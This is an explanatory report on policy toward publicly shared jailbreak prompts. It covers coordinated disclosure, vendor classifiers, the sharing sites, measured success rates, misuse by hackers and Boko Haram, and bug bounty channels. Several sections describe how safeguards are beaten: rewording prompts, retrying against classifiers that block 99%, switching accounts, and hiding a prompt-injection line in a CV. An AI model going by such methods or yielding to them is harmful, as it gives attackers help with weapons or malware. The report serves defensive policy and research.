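# Policy responses to publicly shared jailbreak prompts

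## What jailbreak prompts are and how software flaws are disclosed

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their vendors add safeguards to try to keep them from helping with, for example, building weapons or writing malicious software. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, and a jailbreak prompt is the text used to do it. These prompts are easy to copy, and people post them on forums, code hosts and prompt-sharing sites, where vendors and anyone who wants to use them can read them. Most proposals for governing this sharing borrow from computer security, where researchers and software companies have argued for decades over what someone who finds a flaw in a program should do with that knowledge.

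### What counts as a jailbreak

The definition of a jailbreak is not fully settled. After Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what the hacker called useful answers on explosives, chemistry and other sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. But when Anthropic proposed a way of grading jailbreaks a few weeks later, it defined them as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and treated the usefulness of the result as a matter of severity. The broader definition is better for policy, because under the stricter one a vendor can dismiss an awkward report by denying that it concerns a jailbreak.

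Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, devoted a post to correcting the mistake two years later (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to subvert a model's safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction. As OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses, the hostile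 text comes from a third party. It misleads the model into doing something the user never asked for. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and anyone it harms is outside the conversation.

This difference affects who will accept a report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the cases they counted, and jailbreaking in 27%. They also describe a view that AI flaws need no special treatment because any failure of a security property is a vulnerability, however it happens. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This reasoning covers prompt injection but tends to exclude jailbreaks, since a jailbreak may only give the user information the vendor wanted withheld,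 without exposing anyone's data or breaking into an account.

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a minor kind, which unblocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the vendor blocks out of caution. Vendors worry most about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic explained why in a report on its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Somebody trying to make such a weapon with a model's guidance would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and a jailbreak that unblocks one answer would not help with the rest. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where a single answer revealing an unknown flaw in widely used software could do great damage.

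Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques (Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026.

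### The vendor's layers of defence

Vendors use several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get through all of them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. The innermost layer is training the model to decline dangerous requests.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and block harmful ones. Anthropic trained its first "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have beaten the model's own training. Vendors can also make a classifier stricter. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably innocent requests that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones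 slip by. As a result, programmers with legitimate questions get more refusals, or answers from an older model to which the system diverts blocked requests.

The outermost layer concerns accounts. A vendor can restrict who may use a model, search past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal, and then ban the accounts responsible. But a ban does little about a prompt already in circulation, because it removes one user while the text remains available to everyone else.

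### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Whoever finds a jailbreak that gets through these layers has information that could help the vendor or an attacker. The standard procedure in computer security is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC is a centre that has handled such reports since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

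The finder first reports the flaw privately, either to the vendor or to a coordinator who will pass it on. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, advises vendors to answer within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also advises them to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may undervalue them or disclose them by accident. The vendor then confirms that the flaw is real, judges how dangerous it is and ranks it against other work.

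The vendor then writes and tests a fix, preferably lets the finder check it, and looks for other flaws of the same class. Testing can take longer than a finder expects. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) explained that even a 1% failure rate in its tests could affect millions of customers, and that checking whether an update breaks other products adds to the time needed to check the security repair.

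Meanwhile, the finder keeps the flaw from the public for an agreed period called the embargo, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say customarily lasts a few months. CISA warns against extending it, because somebody else may discover the flaw independently and each additional party who knows about it could leak it.

When the embargo ends, the vendor and the finder publish an advisory describing the flaw, its severity and what customers should do. The finder usually gets credit. Publication also supports deployment, the last phase in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, because customers have to install the patch themselves for much software and have little reason to hurry if they have never heard of the flaw. For the same reason, CISA tells vendors to avoid silent fixes. It also tells them to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid finders to reveal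 what they found. If attackers are already using the flaw, Microsoft's version of the procedure allows publication before a patch exists, with the details going mainly to companies that make protective software.

### Why the security field settled on it

The procedure is a compromise between two camps. One favoured full disclosure, which means publishing every detail of a flaw to everyone at once. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended the practice in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. By his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies fixed the flaws only after researchers published all the details. Schneier argues that a flaw harms a program's users far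 more than the company that sells it, so the company will spend money on a repair only when publicity makes the flaw a problem for the company too.

Vendors also had a case for limiting what researchers published. In 2001 a run of worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars of damage. Culp (2001), who worked at Microsoft, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that security researchers had armed the worms' authors and should stop supplying "blueprints for building these weapons". The dispute was hard to settle by timing alone. The company eEye Digital Security had found the flaw that one of the worms, Code Red, exploited. According to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, eEye told Microsoft in May 2001 and waited until 18 June for a patch before publishing. Critics still blamed eEye for publishing too much detail.

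This led to "responsible disclosure", in which the finder reports a flaw to the vendor some time before publishing it. Schneier thought this was a good idea, but that the delay works only as long as the vendor knows publication will follow. The word "responsible" was itself disputed because it let vendors imply that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In 2010 a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, published a serious Windows flaw four days after reporting it to Microsoft. CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* describes this as the episode that brought the dispute to prominence. That July, Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated".

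Some evidence supports Schneier's condition. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. These figures measure how fast vendors moved, not how many customers attackers reached in the meantime, so they support the threat of publication but don't show how long the head start should be. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2011) called the outcome of the argument over disclosure an "uneasy truce". He reported that it was already weakening as researchers turned to phone companies and device makers that had never been through that argument, and AI vendors are newer still.

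### Where the analogy strains

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can fix the flaw, that the fix will resolve the problem, and that describing the flaw doesn't give people everything they need to exploit it. A software advisory can describe a weakness without including the exploit code, which an attacker then needs skill and time to write. A jailbreak prompt is itself the attack, in plain text, and using it may only require copying and pasting. Anthropic recognises in its draft grading scheme that some jailbreaks need skilled prompting and many retries. But when a prompt works as written, publishing it as evidence also gives readers a working attack.

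Chance complicates the next two steps, confirmation and repair. The same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a vendor who tries it once and sees a refusal has learned little. Repairs are also measured by how often they work. When researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If a prompt gets through exactly 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, account monitoring is designed to detect a hundred near-identical requests, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through lack the detail to help an attacker. Even so, a software patch that let 1% of attacks succeed would not be considered a fix.

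Anthropic suspects that no vendor can achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks at present, so vendors may only be able to lower the rate at which jailbreaks succeed. David C's comparison with SQL injection helps explain why. In that attack, an intruder types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending such input to the database in a way that ensures it is never treated as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives everything as text from which it predicts more text. David C is writing about prompt injection, but one warning also applies to jailbreaks. A filter for known bad phrases fails because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

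Reporting jailbreaks can still help. Google has argued that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. Google is right about making a model immune, but vendors can quickly stop a known technique most of the time. Anthropic did so for the Amazon report in about two weeks, though its new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Vendors of hosted models also have an advantage over traditional software companies, because they control the computers the model runs on. They can apply a new classifier to every user at once, without customers having to install anything.

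That advantage is limited to the vendor's own service. A jailbreak may transfer, meaning that a prompt written for one company's model also works on another's. Willison, writing while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the attacks in a 2023 paper called *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Software has a similar problem when many products share one faulty component, but that component has a maintainer. CERT/CC issued a notice about a weakness common to all machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. This case was harder because nobody owns gradient descent. CERT/CC concluded that the usual approach, in which the vendor is best able to fix the problem, may not suit some flaws in AI.

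Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to fix because their makers cannot recall the copies. As Blue41 points out, a filter on the maker's servers does not affect a copy on someone else's machine. The closest parallel in the CERT guide is a cheap connected device that needs new firmware or physical replacement and may never get either. An embargo on a jailbreak of such a model can give the maker time to improve the next version and companies that host the current one time to add classifiers, but it cannot protect copies already in private hands.

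### Who has to decide

Someone who finds a jailbreak prompt can report it to the vendor (perhaps under an NDA), publish it, sell it, or say nothing. The finder of a software flaw has the same options, but knows roughly what a vendor will do with the report. A vendor that receives a jailbreak report must decide whether to treat the prompt as a flaw and, if so, how much legitimate use to sacrifice to block it. If the prompt is already public, the host, meaning the forum, code host or prompt-sharing site that carries it, must also decide whether to remove the text or leave it where both defenders and attackers can study it.

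The state has to choose whether to leave all this to the other three parties or intervene, as the US government did in June 2026. After officials received reports of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off public access altogether. The think tank CNAS (2026) noted that no government had used export-control powers to restrict an AI model before, and that the severity of the jailbreak was still disputed.

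## Where jailbreak prompts are shared and how well they work

The importance of these policy responses depends on how often shared prompts work and who uses them. Researchers have measured how well the prompts work several times since 2023, on models that keep changing. There is less evidence about who uses them, and most of it comes from a vendor describing misuse of its own model or from interviews with former members of one armed group.

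### Sharing in 2022 and 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the first large survey of jailbreak prompts in circulation. It covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, taken from 14 sources: Reddit forums, servers on the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing sites and two public datasets. The survey counted 1,405 of the prompts (about 9%) as jailbreak prompts, in most cases because users had tagged them that way.

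Most posters seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, quickly adapting them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together carried at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites carried more than 75%. The largest was FlowGPT, where users publish prompts of every kind and label them by topic. Before the shift, a new kind of jailbreak prompt usually reached the websites last, on average 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues think the websites' share grew because users had begun to offer prompts packaged with a model as a ready-made service.

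The move to websites may be less alarming than it looks, because part of the growth there was probably in erotic fiction. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, reused the same collection to train a jailbreak detector and found many of its labels unsuitable. They started with 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks. (This is more than 1,405, perhaps because they counted a text again when it appeared in another place or at another time.) They discarded 1,036 of these, all from FlowGPT, because they were long stories written to draw explicit content out of weakly protected models. Nobody could have reused such a story for, say, a question about malware. Only about 900 of the entries were universal jailbreaks.

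Shen and colleagues also grouped the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 families, which they call "communities". About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small family appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families reached seven sources and lasted 208 days on average. These durations measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, which is only a rough guide to how long it worked. The most widely spread family appeared in January 2023 and stopped circulating in October, possibly because OpenAI and other vendors had patched their models against it.

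Shen and colleagues found that users of one family of jailbreak prompts asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. The prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Surveys of public posts probably miss some of the prompts that users value most.

### How well the early prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy barred its models from answering, 30 in each of 13 areas such as fraud, malware and legal advice. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which makes 107,250 samples, and tested six models. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question, and failed if it refused or only described the subject in general terms.

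On GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, jailbreak attempts succeeded 69% of the time on average, and the best prompt succeeded 99.8% of the time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. OpenAI's list of forbidden subjects included political lobbying and legal opinions, which the models usually provided without a jailbreak. The effect of the prompts is clearer for illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the plain questions and 52% of those with a jailbreak prompt. The test also did not check whether answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer about explosives would count as a success.

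Obscure prompts could work as well as popular ones. In a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families, the average success rate was 64%, and 16 had rates above 95%. A vendor that studied only the popular prompts would have missed these.

The prompts from the large families worked about as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. On the November version, their average success rate fell to 10%. That version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the old jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard against the prompts themselves. But small changes in wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to get around the safeguard.

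### JailbreakChat and the ageing of detectors

Safeguards that recognise known prompts need regular updating, and researchers could estimate how often from the records of the website JailbreakChat. The site ran from early 2023 to 2024 and collected universal jailbreaks. Users uploaded candidate prompts, which the site listed after a brief vetting. Logged-in users could upvote a prompt if it worked or downvote it if it failed, and could change their vote later. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, so a visitor with no skill could take the top prompt, add a harmful request and try it.

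Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site's voting data from 2023, covering 76 universal jailbreaks. They had no record of which prompts people used, so they simulated users' choices. In their model, novices choose prompts in proportion to total votes, while experienced users choose the prompts gaining votes fastest. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day from an even mix of the two kinds of user. They then added the roughly 900 jailbreaks from Shen's collection and 19,650 harmless requests from a public dataset of real chatbot conversations.

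They trained a detector on the first month of this data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They retrained a second detector every week on that week's requests, using its own classifications as the correct labels. When both detectors were set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, the retrained one missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the fixed one missed about 4%. Having people label every request each week gave no better result, so a vendor could keep such a detector current quite cheaply.

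This worked because the popular prompts changed gradually. When the researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were missing from the training data, the self-training detector caught only 9% of one and 12% of the other. A second method, which doesn't depend on wording, caught 40% and 59% of the same two kinds, though it did worse than the self-training detector on ordinary jailbreaks. When a request produces a harmful answer, this method separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries it on ten other harmful questions. If the jailbreak also produces harmful answers to several different kinds of question, it is probably universal.

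The experiment is some evidence that public sharing helps defenders, since most of the attacks used to train the detector came from JailbreakChat. The evidence is limited because votes show which prompts people liked, not what they did with them. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, but the users who kept their prompts off Reddit were already trying to avoid detection in 2023.

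### Lower success rates in 2025

Later models resisted shared prompts much better. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from Discord, Reddit, the code host GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025, leaving 198 after they removed near-duplicates. They made 71 rewritten versions of each and tried them on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these attempts, 2.0% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and the newest Claude models were more vulnerable than the older ones.

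| Source | Share of the 198 prompts | Success rate | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 42.9% | 2.8% | 25 |
| Reddit | 31.3% | 2.1% | 33 |
| GitHub | 18.2% | 1.3% | 53 |
| Security forums | 7.6% | 1.7% | 41 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates, assuming that attempts are independent. Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord's 42.9% as its share of "first-seen" jailbreaks. But they took a single snapshot and left tracing prompts between platforms for later work, so the figure reflects where their software found prompts, not necessarily where the prompts originated. They also describe the differences between platforms as small but statistically reliable.

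The 2% is not directly comparable with Shen's 69%, so the difference does not establish that shared prompts had become 35 times weaker. The 2% is an average over 71 rewritings, some of which may have broken a prompt that worked as posted. A prompt that succeeded in only one of its versions would score 1.4%. Another 45% of the answers were classed as "neutral", a category that includes partial compliance, so the count of successes may leave out some useful answers.

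Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 runs, more than they planned, and attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of prompts they had before removing duplicates. If they tested all 312, the results count the most copied prompts several times. The general finding that most attempts failed would probably survive a correction, but the exact rates for each platform are less reliable.

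### What a low rate means when retries are free

A 98% failure rate is a weaker defence when attackers can retry without penalty, because small chances of success add up. The same is true of a classifier that blocks 99% of attacks. If attempts are independent, a 2% success rate gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. An attacker can also switch models. If each of nine models independently failed to block an attack 2% of the time, at least one would fail in about 17% of cases.

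Attempts are rarely independent, however. An average of 2% could mean that every prompt works occasionally, or that a few work nearly always and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a bad prompt is useless, and the attacker has to find a good one. Shen's results for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 are closer to the second case. The 129 prompts from smaller families succeeded 16% of the time on average, but three of them worked more than 80% of the time. A site that ranks prompts by votes spares its visitors this search, so it is more useful to an attacker than the average quality of its prompts suggests.

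An attacker who keeps retrying may lose the account if the vendor notices. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers who limit the disruption by registering accounts automatically, exploiting free trials and moving from one account to the next. An attacker must also be able to recognise success. Someone who asks for malicious code can run it to check, but a novice who asks about a chemical weapon may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

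### Shared prompts and the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated these surveys with forum prompts on 2026 models, so it is unknown how long a newly posted prompt now keeps working. The closest evidence comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who describe universal jailbreaks built from simple public techniques and mention another that obtained help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Skilled testers combined and adjusted these methods, so the findings don't show that a prompt copied from Discord would work unchanged.

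*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines whether jailbreaking a model makes its answers worse, a question Shen's test left open. If it did, a successful prompt would be less useful to an attacker. The study tested 28 jailbreaks and found that frontier models kept their capabilities. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, from testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and from published research. Experienced testers wrote most of them to attack safeguards in actual use, so they are probably stronger than the average jailbreak posted on a forum. But each was a template that could be applied without further help from a language model, so if one became public, an unskilled person might be able to copy it and get much of the same effect.

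### Attackers who copy public prompts

The most direct evidence of how attackers have used public jailbreak prompts comes from Google, which reported in January 2025 on the misuse of its model Gemini by hackers and propagandists, many of them working for governments. The hacking groups came from more than 20 countries and had found no novel techniques, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Most attempts to jailbreak Gemini took little effort and reused strategies that others had posted publicly, according to Android Authority's summary of the findings.

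Computer Weekly reports that a hacking group of the kind that usually works for a state copied public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added simple programming requests. Gemini wrote a script that converts data from one format to another, which any programming manual could supply, but refused when the group asked for the same script in a different language. Google described only a "handful" of such cases, in which the attackers had trivial success and caused no reported damage.

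Google can report only the misuse it detects, and a jailbreak that works well may be harder to notice than one that fails. It also has a commercial reason to stress that Gemini's safeguards held. But its later reports are more worrying, and they hardly mention copied prompts. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) found that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that itself uses an AI model. Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* describes an attacker who found a false pretext that worked on Gemini and kept reusing it. Google then disabled the attacker's accounts and infrastructure and strengthened its classifiers. A rule about sharing prompts would have made no difference in this case, because the attacker did not need a public one.

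Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 tracker also describes state-backed hackers inventing cover stories for their requests. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week, but the model refused to build the tools that broke Google's rules. Up to then, Google had seen no state-backed group gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. The same report describes criminal services such as Xanthorox, which claims to run its own model but resells access to jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such services can use a jailbroken model without finding a prompt themselves.

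In May 2026 Google reported a more serious case. Criminals had written an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker and planned to use it against many victims at once. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the flaw itself. The case is better evidence of danger from AI than the copied prompts of 2025, but Google does not connect the exploit to a jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw attackers experimenting with a public GitHub collection of more than 85,000 past software flaws, which can help a model look for new ones. A ban on jailbreak prompts would not remove this collection, because it is reference material.

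### The Boko Haram interviews

Barton-Cooper and Gleave begin their case for better reporting channels with the example of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group that reportedly trains members to jailbreak models. The claim comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. ASIS International gives the study's title as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*.

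The fullest account is HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that foreign operatives visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. A former member quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* recalled trainers giving demonstrations with a projector. Both factions then set up specialist units to query the chatbots for commanders, and ordinary fighters generally had no access. Trained users could ask the foreign trainers for help when a model refused, and could switch accounts if a vendor blocked one.

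There is good evidence that the group tried to get past safeguards, and fair evidence that it sometimes succeeded. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, writes that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". The evidence comes from former members' memories, and some of their requests were for general information that a model might have given anyone. It is also unclear how old the models were, because the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but the training that the former members described began in 2023. The study did not test whether the same methods would beat current safeguards.

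The accounts of jailbreak training describe teaching in person and through a network of contacts, and they don't mention prompts copied from websites. The trainers may still have learned from public posts. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered jailbreak training since 2023, when Reddit and Discord were full of working prompts. But removing the posts does little to stop a group that already has its own instructors.

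The damage is hardest to establish. Former Boko Haram members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But as HSToday notes, the study does not measure how much the models added, or claim that any attack would not have happened without them. Juelich told the news agency AFP that chatbots add to what the internet offers by giving step-by-step instruction and the chance to ask specific questions. That could plausibly help a group that already builds bombs. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives a reason to doubt that AI will transform terrorism soon. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and many groups prefer such methods because they are dependable. Boko Haram's reported use of AI has so far involved conventional methods like these, although some of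 the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons.

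## How vendors receive reports: bounties, secrecy terms and safe harbour

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants it fixed has to learn where to report it, what to sign first, who will judge it and what they may say about it afterwards. A company's disclosure policy often answers these questions for ordinary software flaws, but for jailbreaks the answers depend on the vendor and the kind of harm. The vendors that pay the most require a non-disclosure agreement.

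### What the policies of 264 vendors cover

Piao and colleagues drew their sample of 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists, which range from language models to data-analysis platforms. To find each company's disclosure policy, they searched the web, bug bounty platforms and security.txt files, where websites tell people how to report flaws. They sorted the contents of the policies by hand and compared archived versions to see when AI first appeared in them.

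A study of 264 companies found no reporting channel at 96 of them, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while 16% accepted reports without paying and 8% gave little more than a contact address. The 36% figure overstates the problem for someone who has jailbroken a well-known chatbot, because only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel. The share was 68% among companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms, which outsiders may find harder to reach and attack.

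A company with a reporting channel may still refuse jailbreak reports. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws of any kind in their policies. Of those 48, 11 mentioned jailbreaking and three of the 11 accepted reports of it (27%), while 14 mentioned prompt injection and ten of the 14 accepted it (71%). These percentages are based on so few policies that one company changing its position would move the jailbreaking figure by nine points. The three vendors that accepted jailbreaks make up about 1% of the whole sample.

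The study sorts the vendors into three profiles:

- The 46 proactive vendors explain how people should report AI flaws.
- The 115 silent vendors have a channel but have not updated their policies to deal with AI.
- The 103 restrictive vendors include the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

(The 46 and the seven make 53, five more than the 48 vendors that supposedly mention AI, so the study must have classified a few policies inconsistently.)

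The profiles do not reliably predict what happens to a jailbreak report. A silent vendor may still act on an AI report. The coding tool Cursor has patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy never mentions AI. Google and Meta are proactive vendors, among the nine the study counts as "active supporters" of AI reports, but both exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. The study places OpenAI among eight vendors that take reports of AI problems through a separate form or address and pay nothing for them. That was still roughly true when the study's records ended in August 2025.

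Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for a programme designed to protect customers from one another, but it is a weak reason to ignore a jailbreak that helps somebody build a weapon.

### Where a finder can send a jailbreak in 2026

Vendors have only recently begun paying for jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks, but each has several reporting channels, and a finder can easily pick the wrong one.

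OpenAI's largest rewards are for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, plus bonuses. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this category in its rules for cataloguing vulnerabilities and tells finders to use "dedicated channels" instead.

One candidate is OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March and covers misuse that falls outside conventional security (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Hostile text that takes over a user's AI agent qualifies, for example, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. Few jailbreaks will have such a fix,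 since vendors usually reduce a jailbreak's success rate rather than eliminate it.

The channel that does accept jailbreaks covers only biology. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, moved it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants to the private programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign an NDA if accepted.

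The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 for its public bug bounty on HackerOne put jailbreaks out of scope and give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) takes much the same approach, but gives a different address and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. The policy promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but doesn't say whether this extends to jailbreaks. Anthropic also runs a private bounty for CBRN jailbreaks and, since July 2026, an open programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Fable 5.

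Google has become more restrictive. Its 2023 rules excluded harmful answers that anyone could already find online (Google, 2023), a sensible test of whether a jailbreak matters. The AI reward programme it announced in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks altogether, as SecurityWeek reported, though Google still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and another is a form for complaining that an answer is illegal in the user's country. Neither has a place to describe how the jailbreak works. Users receive no acknowledgement after pressing the button, and Google warns on the form that it may take no action.

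According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta also excludes jailbreaks, as does SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which refers finders to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one report to one company, and SpaceXAI may have acted on it without saying so. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the vendor has fixed the problem, and has no date after which publishing would be safe.

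The table compares the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic that accept jailbreaks.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can report | Top reward | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic CBRN bounty | Universal jailbreaks for CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants | $25,000 (2025) | Yes |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No |
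| Anthropic email address | Jailbreaks of any kind | Anyone | None stated | None stated |

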